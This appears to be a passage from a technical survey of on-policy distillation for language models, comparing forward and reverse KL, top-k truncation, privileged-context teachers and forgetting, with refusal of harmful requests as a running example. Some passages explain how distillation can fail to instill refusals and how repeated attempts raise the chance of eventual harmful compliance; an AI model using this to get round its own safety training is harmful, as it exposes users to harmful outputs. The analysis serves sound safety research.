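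$$\frac{\partial\,\text{reverse KL}}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)} - \text{reverse KL}\right]$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the token's score.

| First token | Student | Teacher | Forward-KL gradient | Reverse-KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.88 | −0.12 |
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Here | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.06 |

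For "Sorry", the forward-KL gradient is 0.02 − 0.90 = −0.88. The reverse KL at this prefix is about 2.19, and the log ratio for "Sorry" is log(0.02/0.90) = −3.81. The reverse-KL gradient is therefore 0.02 × (−3.81 − 2.19) = −0.12. Forward KL pushes the refusal up about seven times as hard as reverse KL.

Reverse KL also raises the probability of "Here", which starts another compliant answer. The student overuses "Here" slightly less than "Sure", so its log ratio is below the average. If the logits could move independently, about 93% of the probability leaving "Sure" in the first small step would go to "Here" and only 7% to "Sorry". With forward KL, "Sorry" would get 39%. Later steps under reverse KL would correct this, because "Here" becomes more overused than "Sure" as its probability grows.

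The sampled-token version makes the cause easier to see. When the student draws "Sure", the signal is log(0.05/0.60), or −2.48. The update lowers the logit for "Sure" and, as Song and Zheng explain, raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to the student's current probabilities. "Here" therefore rises 19 times as much as "Sorry". "Sorry" gets a large push only when the student draws it, which happens once in 50 tries on average but accounts for 62% of the average push toward "Sorry".

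The balance between the divergences changes with how often the student already refuses. Here the teacher's probabilities stay the same, and "Sure" and "Here" share the rest of the student's probability in the same ratio as before:

| Student's probability of "Sorry" | Forward-KL gradient | Reverse-KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| 0.02 | −0.88 | −0.12 |
| 0.002 | −0.90 | −0.017 |
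| 0.0002 | −0.90 | −0.002 |

When the student's probability of refusing is 0.30, reverse KL gives a slightly larger gradient than forward KL. As that probability approaches zero, the reverse-KL gradient vanishes, because the factor $\pi(a)$ shrinks much faster than the log ratio grows. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same limit and stresses that it concerns the speed of learning. Both divergences still reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher.

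Reverse KL can produce a much larger gradient than forward KL on a token that the student often generates but the teacher gives almost no probability. With two tokens, if the student gives one a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reverse-KL gradient on that token is about 3.4. The forward-KL gradient is 0.6 and cannot exceed 1. Piskorz and colleagues note that such large gradients can destabilise training.

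### Behaviour the student never shows

These gradients suggest that reverse KL will readily strengthen a refusal the student already writes occasionally, but will not easily instill one it never writes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *ErrOPD* using a harmless error. They fine-tuned teachers to end an eight-item list after the seventh item about 20% of the time. Their students initially did this in at most one sample in 808. All the students then trained on their own rollouts with the same learning rate, so that only the divergence differed. After 42 updates, forward KL had raised the error rate by an average of 13 to 23 percentage points in each setting, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

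The size of the gradient at that one decision seems to explain the difference. When Li and colleagues scaled up the reverse-KL gradient there to match the size of the forward-KL gradient, without changing its direction, students in both model pairs they tried learned the error. Reverse KL computed over the whole vocabulary also transmitted almost nothing in 42 updates, so unlucky sampling does not explain the difference.

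Reverse KL only delayed the error. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students learned it. Qwen3 students that started with the error in only 0.11% of their samples learned it within 42 updates. A student could also learn the error through a more common behaviour. One student often ran past the end of the list, and as the flawed teacher taught it to stop, it also began to stop early.

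The formula predicts which divergence transmits the error, but not how fast. All of a model's logits depend on the same weights, so an update at one prefix also changes the logits at others. Li and colleagues tested only errors and leave open whether rare beneficial behaviour, such as refusal in a compliant student, is delayed in the same way.

One remedy is to train on teacher-written responses first. Thinking Machines notes that supervised fine-tuning can make the student assign probability to tokens it would not otherwise produce, and that reverse KL then works within the set of tokens the student can now produce. The 0.11% result suggests that a short first stage might be enough for behaviour that depends on a single token.

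Developers can also add forward KL at selected positions, but the selection rule matters. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) add it where the teacher is uncertain, which they define as entropy (a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability) above 0.8. They did this because reverse KL had made their student less varied than its teacher. Only 6.8% of the student's tokens came at high-entropy positions, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's. In the refusal example, the teacher's entropy is about 0.39, so only reverse KL would apply. Song and Zheng describe another method, AOPD, which shows the student the teacher's preferred tokens whenever the sampled-token signal is zero or negative. In the example, that would happen on 98% of draws.

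The choice of divergence may matter most when the useful guidance comes early in a response, as it does in a refusal. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), which studies teachers with extra context, reports that forward KL did better when meaningful guidance was limited to the early tokens, and suggests the vanishing gradient as a possible reason.

### What top-k truncation can omit

Comparing full distributions takes a lot of compute, since current vocabularies can exceed 200,000 tokens. Many developers therefore keep only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps the student's top 16. If "Sorry" is not among a compliant student's 16 most probable first tokens, the loss omits it, even if the teacher gives it a 90% probability.

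Keeping the teacher's top tokens solves that problem but leaves open how to handle the remaining probability. *ResOPD* (2026) shows that if the reverse-KL sum simply omits the other tokens, the loss is lowest when the student puts about 63% of its probability on them, even if the teacher puts almost none there.

A common fix is to rescale both models' kept probabilities so that they add up to 1. This removes the outward push, but the student can then move probability to other tokens without raising the loss. Suppose the teacher's top two tokens are "Sorry" at 0.90 and "I" at 0.05, and the student gives them 0.018 and 0.001. After rescaling, both models have about 95% on "Sorry" and 5% on "I", so the loss is zero even though the student puts 98% of its probability on other openings. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns of this failure, and *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation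 Never Computes* (2026) argues that the field has wrongly assumed that rescaling accounts for the missing probability.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes a better option, which is to treat all the omitted tokens as one extra category. The student in the example would then assign 0.981 probability to that category and the teacher 0.05, so the loss would be large. The student still gets no guidance on how to divide probability among the omitted tokens, which matters if an important one is rare. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* cites a study of tool use in which truncation dropped tokens that were critical to a decision, even though the kept tokens held 99.99% of the probability. *ResOPD* addresses this by adding a correction when the student samples an omitted token.

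### When the teacher continues the mistake

Even an exact comparison with the teacher is only as good as the teacher's predictions after the student's prefix. Teachers succeed less often after longer student-written prefixes, which could be due to the length of the prefixes or the errors in them. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates these two effects by cutting 150 correct and 150 incorrect solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter student at several points and having a 4-billion-parameter teacher continue from each.

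On the correct solutions, the teacher reached the right answer at least 93% of the time, however long the prefix was. On incorrect solutions to problems it could usually solve by itself, its success fell from 82% with no prefix to 29% when the prefix ran nearly to the end of the solution. The share of its continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. About a third of all training tokens came at points where the teacher would rarely have recovered.

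Yet the same teacher was fairly good at spotting errors when asked to look for them. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it flagged were real, whether or not it could continue correctly from that point. So it could recognise a mistake and still carry on from it, and on-policy distillation uses only its next-token predictions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested whether training on student errors corrects them. They trained a Qwen3 student only on 904 competition problems that it had solved at most 75% of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations that they counted, even though the student's divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. If each configuration were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be 0.0078. The same training program raised another student's accuracy from 43.6% to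 48.2% on easier problems, so a bug probably didn't cause the drop.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size, because the test had 30 problems and the untrained student's score ranged from 40.0% to 46.7% when Yang and colleagues repeated it. The experiment shows that a student can move closer to its teacher while getting worse at the task. It does not prove that wrong prefixes were the cause, because the successful run used a different student and different problems. The continuation test is more direct evidence that they were.

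The teacher's guidance can deteriorate partway through a failed response. To limit the damage, *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first trains the teacher to finish the student's partial solutions correctly. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses only the early part of a failed response, before the guidance deteriorates.

All of these studies used mathematics. A developer could test refusals in the same way, by cutting harmful replies off at several points, letting the teacher continue, and counting how often it stops instead of completing the reply. If the teacher usually finishes a harmful reply, such as a phishing email, training on those prefixes will teach the student to do the same.

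### A teacher with extra context

When the teacher is the student itself with extra information in its prompt, researchers call that information privileged, because the student will not have it in use. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the teacher a worked solution $s$ to each problem $x$. The student sees only the problem and writes the response, and the loss is

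$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,s)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,s,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The program treats the first distribution as a fixed target and changes only the student's predictions.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the slope of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The teacher's prompt also includes the solution, that the derivative is $6x + 2$, which gives 14, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The program then appends the student's response and reads off the teacher's probabilities. If the student has written $3x + 2$ for the derivative, the teacher will probably give that "3" a low probability because the correct formula is in its prompt. The model does not need a stronger teacher, but it must be able to use the solution. Yang and colleagues tested their untrained student on 57 problems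 it had never solved, and it solved only 17.5% of them when its prompt included a worked solution.

The critique-guided method varies this idea by using the teacher's ability to spot errors. The teacher lists the errors in a failed solution, and the student sees this list while rewriting the solution from the last error. The teacher then scores the rewrite with the list still in its prompt, while the student trains without it. Three quarters of the way through the remaining text, the teacher could reach the right answer 67% of the time on the rewrites, compared with 14% on the original solutions.

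The student has to imitate predictions that depend on text missing from its prompt. With forward KL, the best it can do is average the teacher's predictions over all the hidden texts that might accompany that prompt. This is not a problem if the hidden text is always the same. For example, a safety instruction that applies to every request can, in principle, become part of the student's ordinary behaviour. Worked solutions differ from problem to problem, so the student can learn the method but not the answer to the next problem.

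The student may pick up habits that make sense only for a model that has seen the solution. A teacher given the answer 14 can state it without deriving it, and a student that copies this habit will state answers without working them out. In the critique-guided experiments, students whose hidden feedback contained only the correct answer did worse than students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation, and the researchers suggest this habit as the likely reason. Students can also copy confidence that only the hidden text justified.

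How much a student absorbs from its teacher depends on both the divergence and who writes the training text. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and gave the student no such instruction. The student mostly stayed in English when it trained on its own text with reverse KL. It switched almost entirely to Spanish when it trained on its own text with forward KL, or on the teacher's text with either divergence. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the teacher still assigned high probability to English continuations once a response had begun in English, so reverse KL had little to correct. If so, a student could also fail to learn a safety instruction in the teacher's prompt, because the teacher might assign high probability to further compliance once the student has begun to comply with a harmful request.

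## What student-generated outputs change for skills

On-policy distillation has produced large gains in mathematics with little computation, which is the main argument for using it. But the best-known results compare whole training procedures, which differ in more than who wrote the training text. When researchers changed one setting at a time, student-written text made little difference on short tasks and helped more on longer or harder ones. The choice of divergence and the learning rate often mattered more.

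### Gains in mathematics

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model not yet trained as an assistant, on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The student then scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, on roughly 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%.

Thinking Machines extrapolated from the first 400,000 prompts that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million to reach the same score. On that estimate, on-policy distillation took about 9 times less computation, or about 30 times less if the developer also has to generate the teacher's answers for fine-tuning. Both figures include the computation the teacher uses to score the student's text. The on-policy stage also used a different teacher, Qwen3-8B, which may account for some of the improvement.

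In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps and used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached its teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps. The teacher scored every token, so each response provided far more guidance than in reinforcement learning. Another copy practised on a single problem, a limit involving cube roots, and came close to the teacher's score after 5,120 attempts. Because one problem cannot teach much mathematics, the student probably had most of the necessary knowledge already and learned to use it more reliably.

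These experiments followed a similar comparison in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen developers took an 8-billion-parameter student that had already been through off-policy distillation and continued its training in two ways:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
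| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. However, the 1,800 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher, a larger Qwen3 model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Developers who don't already have such a teacher would need to add that computation. The table also doesn't include a student trained for another 1,800 GPU-hours on teacher-written answers, so it doesn't show an advantage over off-policy distillation.

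### Why comparisons with reinforcement learning cannot settle the matter

Much of the earlier evidence for training on student-written text comes from comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning. Piskorz and colleagues list three benefits that researchers have claimed from these comparisons: less forgetting, changes to fewer weights, and better performance on unfamiliar problems.

Suppose a model trains on a problem with a 500-token solution. In SFT, it learns to predict each token of a correct solution that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes several solutions itself, and a program marks each one right or wrong. The two methods therefore differ in who writes the text and in the objective, and reinforcement learning gives each response one mark based on an answer key instead of 500 targets from a worked solution. The optimisation procedure usually differs too. If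 the model trained with reinforcement learning forgets less, any of these differences could be the reason.

Distillation allows a cleaner test, because a teacher can supply its probabilities for any text. A researcher can change the source of the responses and keep everything else the same, including the divergence.

### Changing one setting at a time

Piskorz and colleagues independently varied the source of the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. In their main experiments, they distilled Llama 3.1 8B teachers into Llama 3.2 1B students, and they repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in medicine and in science, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three given numbers to reach a target. The researchers first trained a separate teacher for each task so that it would have a skill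 to pass on.

Each setting had two options, which gave eight combinations. For each task, each combination had three students, trained with different random seeds. Each student trained for 150 steps of 32 responses, and the loss compared the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

Averaged over the three tasks, the best combination with student-written text reached 72% accuracy, and the best with teacher-written text reached 73%. Forward KL gave between 71% and 73% whoever wrote the text and at either learning rate. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The medical questions show how strongly the settings interact:

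| Divergence | Learning rate | Student-written text | Teacher-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.00001 | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Forward KL | 0.00005 | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Reverse KL | 0.00001 | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Reverse KL | 0.00005 | 59.3% | 46.0% |

At the lower learning rate, student-written text was ahead by 64 points with reverse KL but behind by one point with forward KL. The 5.7% is imprecise because results for that combination varied widely between seeds, and it rose to 27.0% when the teacher sampled its text at a higher temperature. The general pattern still fits the gradients of the two divergences. Reverse KL mainly corrects tokens that the student overuses, so it works best on text that contains the student's own habits.

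To test this further, Piskorz and colleagues generated training text from blends of the two models:

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid c)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid c)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\;q(a\mid c)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

Here $\pi$ is the student and $q$ is the teacher. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the student's own text, $\lambda = -1$ gives the teacher's, and values outside that range exaggerate the difference. On Countdown, students trained with forward KL stayed above 80% accuracy across the whole range of $\lambda$, and their scores varied by only 5.2 points at the lower learning rate. With reverse KL, students at the lower rate did much better when trained on student-like text, while training at the higher rate was unstable and sometimes collapsed.

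Students with similar final scores can have trained very differently. With forward KL on their own text, some students wrote largely incoherent responses for a phase of training. The divergence was low during this phase because the teacher's next-token predictions on incoherent text were almost as uncertain as the student's. The opening tokens improved first, which gave the teacher coherent prefixes, and the improvement then spread along the response. A low divergence on student-written text therefore does not by itself show that the student has learned anything.

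The learning rate largely determined how much the students forgot. Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting as the change in average score on seven benchmarks unrelated to the training task, including tests of knowledge, coding and instruction following. At the lower rate, the average changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. It mattered much less who wrote the training text. In one set of runs with Qwen students at the higher rate, more student-like text was even associated with more forgetting, although these runs used a single seed.

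Learning the task also did not require much forgetting. With forward KL, students at the lower rate learned the task about as well as students at the higher rate and kept nearly all their other abilities. Most of the forgetting at the higher rate happened in the first 50 steps. The seven benchmarks did not test whether students still refused harmful requests, so these results may not hold for refusals.

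The learning rate also determined how many weights changed. At the lower rate, 85.3% to 89.6% of the student's weights stayed nearly unchanged, compared with 51.9% to 60.0% at the higher rate. In every matched comparison, training on teacher-written text left at least as many weights nearly unchanged as training on student-written text. So two of the three claimed benefits of on-policy training, less forgetting and sparser changes, did not appear when the other settings were equal.

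Scoring one sampled token at a time gave the same pattern as computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary. Removing the usual cap on the size of each gradient made reverse KL much worse but did not produce a consistent gap between student-written and teacher-written text.

### Harder problems and longer answers

The third claimed benefit did appear when Piskorz and colleagues gave the Countdown students puzzles with four numbers instead of three, without further training. Students that had trained on more student-like text scored 10–15% higher, whichever divergence they were trained with. One possible reason is that students make more mistakes on harder puzzles, and those that trained on their own text have had more practice at continuing after a mistake.

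The advantage did not reliably last through further training. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best results came from students that had learned from teacher-written text, even though they had started near 0%. So a student's score right after distillation poorly predicted how much it could still learn.

The main experiments may understate the value of student-written text because the answers were short. In the Llama experiments, the teachers' responses averaged between 94 and 135 tokens. If a student departs from its teacher with probability 0.001 at each token, it has about a 10% chance of doing so within 100 tokens and a 46% chance within 622.

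The teacher's answers averaged that length in a follow-up on mathematics, where the student scored 53.1% before training. Training on student-written text with reverse KL and the lower learning rate gave the best score, 59.0%. But Piskorz and colleagues ran each combination only once and picked the best checkpoint on the same test they used for the reported scores, which favours unstable runs. They call the advantage suggestive.

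*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) also varied the author of the text and the divergence separately, and its results support the same conclusion. Student-written prefixes raised average accuracy by 1.80 points across all matched comparisons, and by 3.55 points after training on responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The effect therefore seems to grow with length, as the theory of accumulating errors predicts, but it is still modest.

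The effect of using student-written text is larger when training covers only part of each response. Zhang and colleagues, who applied the loss only to the opening of a solution, got their best results from student-written text with reverse KL. Forward KL on teacher-written openings often left the student worse than before training. Piskorz and colleagues found that forward KL works on any text, but they trained on complete responses, which may explain the difference. A student that learns only to begin like its teacher may be unable to continue from that beginning.

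The students in the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote at most about 2,000 tokens. Larger models write much longer chains of reasoning, where training on student-written text could matter more. But a larger student might make fewer mistakes per token, which would reduce its benefit from this training.

### New facts and better use of old ones

A student's mathematics score can rise because it has learned new facts or because it has become better at using facts it already knew, and the score alone does not show which. Tang and Yang (2026) separated the two with an invented arithmetic in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. They made up 25 operations, each defined by a random table that maps every pair of digits to a digit. The operations work digit by digit, so applying one to 1234 and 5678 might give 9025. Because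 the tables are random, a model cannot work out one entry from the others and has to memorise them all.

The skill in this arithmetic is combining operations in the right order. In a chain such as $((a \circ b) \circ c) \circ d$, each step after the first uses the previous result. In a tree such as $(a \circ b) \circ (c \circ d)$, the model has to keep the result of $a \circ b$ while it computes $c \circ d$. Tang and Yang's tests used trees with seven operations.

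Tang and Yang distilled teachers into four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, using student-written text and reverse KL. Each student could already recall 20 of the tables and follow chains. One teacher could also recall the other five tables, and another could also solve trees. Students of the tree teacher solved 79% of trees with shapes absent from their training. Control students, each taught by a copy of its own starting model, solved less than 1%. Students of the table teacher correctly answered only 13% of single-step questions about the new tables.

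Tang and Yang then separately varied who wrote the text, student or teacher, and which divergence was used in two of the models. Accuracy on the new tables depended almost entirely on the divergence. On student-written text, forward KL raised accuracy from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B. On teacher-written text, forward KL gave 54% and 93%. A student that does not know a table entry may give the right digit very little probability, and reverse KL then hardly raises that probability.

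For the trees, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text mattered more than the choice of divergence. In Qwen3-4B, the two divergences gave almost the same accuracy on student-written text, 77% and 76%. Across both models and both divergences, correct worked solutions were more probable with student-written text than with teacher-written text, and accuracy was higher in three of the four comparisons. In Qwen3-4B with forward KL, the typical probability of a correct solution roughly doubled.

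The title of Tang and Yang's paper slightly overstates the result, because an answer counted as correct only if all four digits were right. In one error they print, the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135, getting three digits right. If errors in different digits were independent, the 11% score for Qwen3-4B would mean that about 58% of digits were correct, compared with 10% from guessing. The true share is lower if errors cluster in the same answers. Reverse KL may therefore have taught part of each table, though much less than forward KL did.

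Tang and Yang found a similar contrast with real questions. They fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, after which it answered 85% of them correctly. On-policy distillation with reverse KL on the same questions lowered the student's score from 11.3% to 9.6%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher raised its student's score from 17.4% to 23.9% on 201 new competition problems. That is a gain of only 13 problems, and students of the facts teacher also gained 4. Tang and Yang did not try forward KL in this test, so the results do not show whether the choice of divergence explains why the student failed to learn the facts.

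Some of the gain in reasoning may not depend on the teacher. Tang and Yang cite work by Ding and Zhang, who used no teacher but matched the reasoning gains of on-policy distillation by suppressing tokens to which the student itself gave low probability. If a student improves mainly by choosing fewer of these tokens, its higher score is weak evidence that it has learned anything specific to the teacher.

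A developer can teach a student facts and improve its execution with the same method. On Qwen3-4B, ToDi, which weights forward and reverse KL separately for each token in the vocabulary, gave 64% on the new tables and 86% on unseen trees. Both scores were about 10 points higher than with forward KL alone. The entropy-based method of Jin and colleagues reached only 14% on the tables, probably because a teacher that has memorised a table rarely gives high-entropy predictions.

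For a student that nearly always complies, refusing at the start of a reply resembles a missing table entry, while stopping halfway through a harmful reply is closer to solving a tree. If these comparisons hold, the results fit the prediction that student-written text matters more for late refusals than for early ones.

### Variety in the answers

A student can become more accurate while its answers become less varied. Researchers measure variety with entropy or with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@k reflects variety because extra attempts don't help a model that always writes the same solution.

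The loss of variety in on-policy distillation comes mainly from reverse KL. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* tested forward and reverse KL on teacher-written and student-written text, using mathematics problems and a student with 0.6 billion parameters. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with all three teachers and both kinds of text. Student-written text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times the effect. Each combination had only one run, though *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* also found that the divergence affected entropy more than the source of the text did.

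A short argument explains why forward KL increases variety. Suppose training has reached a point where small changes to the student's weights no longer reduce the loss. Then multiplying all its raw scores by a number slightly above or below 1 does not reduce the loss either. Working through that condition gives, on average over the training prefixes,

$$H(\pi) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $H$ is entropy. The student ends up more uncertain than its teacher by exactly the amount of divergence that training could not remove. A student that matches its teacher perfectly has the same entropy, while one too small to do so spreads its probability more widely. Reverse KL has no such guarantee and usually lowers entropy in practice.

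The extra variety from forward KL can be useful. Piskorz and colleagues found that, among students with similar single-attempt accuracy on Countdown, those trained with forward KL had clearly higher pass@10. But reverse KL can filter out a teacher's incidental habits, as it did in the test with a Spanish-speaking teacher.

In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied on-policy distillation with reverse KL to eight pairs of teachers and students. Accuracy on a single attempt rose in all eight. With 1,024 attempts, however, three of the four mathematics students did worse than before distillation. On AIME 2024, one of them gained 7.8 points with a single attempt but lost 16.7 points, or five of the 30 problems, with 1,024.

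Such a reversal can happen when a student improves on problems it often solves and gets worse on problems it rarely solves. Suppose its chance of solving one problem rises from 50% to 70%, while its chance on another falls from 1% to 0.1%. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 25.5% to 35.05%. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it was almost certain to solve both before training, but afterward its chance of solving the harder one is only 64%. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen during training even if the teacher is better than the student on every problem.

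The reversal does not always occur. Both students trained on factual questions improved at both one attempt and 1,024. Both coding students also improved at one attempt and at the largest number Ge and colleagues allowed them, which was 512 or fewer. The factual students gained only about one point at one attempt, which fits Tang and Yang's finding that on-policy distillation with reverse KL adds few facts. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, on-policy distillation improved pass@64, while Tang and Yang note that reinforcement learning from the same starting point left it unchanged. Ge and colleagues did not train any students on teacher-written text, so we cannot tell from their results whether student-written text caused the losses.

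The same arithmetic applies to harmful requests, where varied outputs are a risk. A model that complies with a request 0.1% of the time has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 1,024 independent attempts. Two students with nearly the same attack success rate on a single attempt could therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to eventually comply when a user keeps trying.

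## Keeping behaviours the student already had

Teaching a model something new can weaken behaviours that the new training data don't cover. On-policy distillation can restore some of the behaviours a student has lost, and in many experiments on-policy training caused far less forgetting than SFT. But SFT causes much less forgetting at a lower learning rate. Most of the evidence concerns instruction following and skills, not safety.

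### A company assistant

For its assistant trained on internal company documents, Thinking Machines tested knowledge with questions about the documents and behaviour with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The training had three parts:

1. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the documents alone.
2. In a separate run, it fine-tuned the original model on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% chat data. The chat prompts came from Tulu 3, an open training collection, and Qwen3-8B itself wrote the answers.
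3. It then applied on-policy distillation to the model from the second run, using Tulu 3 prompts and no documents. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Questions about documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After the 70–30 mixture | 36% | 79% |
| After the mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The student kept the new knowledge through the last stage, and its score for that knowledge rose by five points. The teacher knew little about the documents, so it can't have supplied the extra answers. Thinking Machines describes the rise as positive transfer from chat ability. The student had probably become better at answering questions with what it already knew.

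Mixing in chat data protected instruction following more than distillation did. It cut the loss from 40 points to 6, and distillation then recovered 4 of those 6. Thinking Machines doesn't report distilling the model trained on documents alone, which had lost far more. No proportion of chat data preserved the original IFEval score. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model, learned less from the documents and still weakened instruction following.

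Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried the same repair on models with worse damage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, tool use or medical questions, then distilled from the original model on general prompts. Science training lowered the IFEval score from 74.3% to 35.3%, and the repair raised it only to 52.9%. The repair recovered 38% of the lost points after tool-use training and 62% after medical training. It changed accuracy on the newly learned tasks by at most 0.2 points.

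### Fine-tuning a model on its own samples

SFT on a student's own text can damage behaviour the student already had. Thinking Machines sampled answers to Tulu 3 prompts from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate.

The result is surprising because the average update at the start is zero. At a prefix $c$, averaging the SFT update over tokens $a$ drawn from the model $\pi$ gives

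$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid c)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid c) \;=\; \nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid c) \;=\; \nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

A real batch is finite, however. Suppose a model begins its answer to a question with "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time. In SFT, each sampled "Yes" pushes that token's logit up by 0.3, and each "No" pushes it down by 0.7. Seven "Yes" answers and three "No" answers cancel. With eight "Yes" answers and two "No" answers, the total push is 8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.0, and the model shifts toward "Yes" by chance.

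After that first shift, the samples come from an older version of the model. Thinking Machines suggests that errors then build up as they do in any off-policy training, which is plausible but incomplete. On average, later updates pull the student back toward the original model's probabilities, at least on prefixes that the original wrote. But each new batch also adds noise, which increases with the learning rate. This fits the company's observation that the IFEval score stopped falling when the learning rate shrank during training, but had not recovered by the time the rate reached zero.

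On-policy distillation avoids this noise at the start. If the teacher is an identical copy of the student, the score $\log(q/\pi)$ is zero for every token the student could draw. If the student drifts later, the fixed teacher corrects it on the prefixes the student now writes. A developer could also remove the initial noise without fresh rollouts by training the student to match the original model's full next-token probabilities on fixed samples. So SFT on a model's own samples differs from on-policy distillation in its training targets as well as in the source of its text.

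In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that training a model on its own text offered little protection. They had models answer training questions, kept only the correct answers, and fine-tuned each model on its own. When Llama 3.2 1B learned general-knowledge questions this way, its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. Because they discarded wrong answers, the average update was not zero even at the start, so the experiment tested learning from a model's own successes rather than from pure noise.

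*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, found little or no harm from SFT on a model's own chat answers. The study used LoRA and 200 questions per benchmark, so it could have missed a drop of a few points. Thinking Machines had also chosen a learning rate suited to absorbing documents, which may have made its updates unusually noisy.

### The case for on-policy data

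Chen and colleagues made the best-known case that on-policy data reduce forgetting, though their on-policy method was mainly reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learned from answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The drop is the average decline in performance on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

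| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
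| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chat performance fell even more after SFT. The Llama model began with a 41.6% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers. Its win rate was 0.0% after SFT on Countdown puzzles, but 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. Removing their reinforcement learning penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most settings. A simpler algorithm, without the usual comparison of several answers to the same question, learned less but also forgot little in most cases. The most informative test kept SFT and changed only how recent the text was. When the Qwen students wrote new answers only at the start of each pass through the prompts, rather than at every step, they matched the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no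 forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues extended the argument to distillation with an on-policy method called self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees an expert's answer in its prompt. The original model averaged 65.5% on six general benchmarks:

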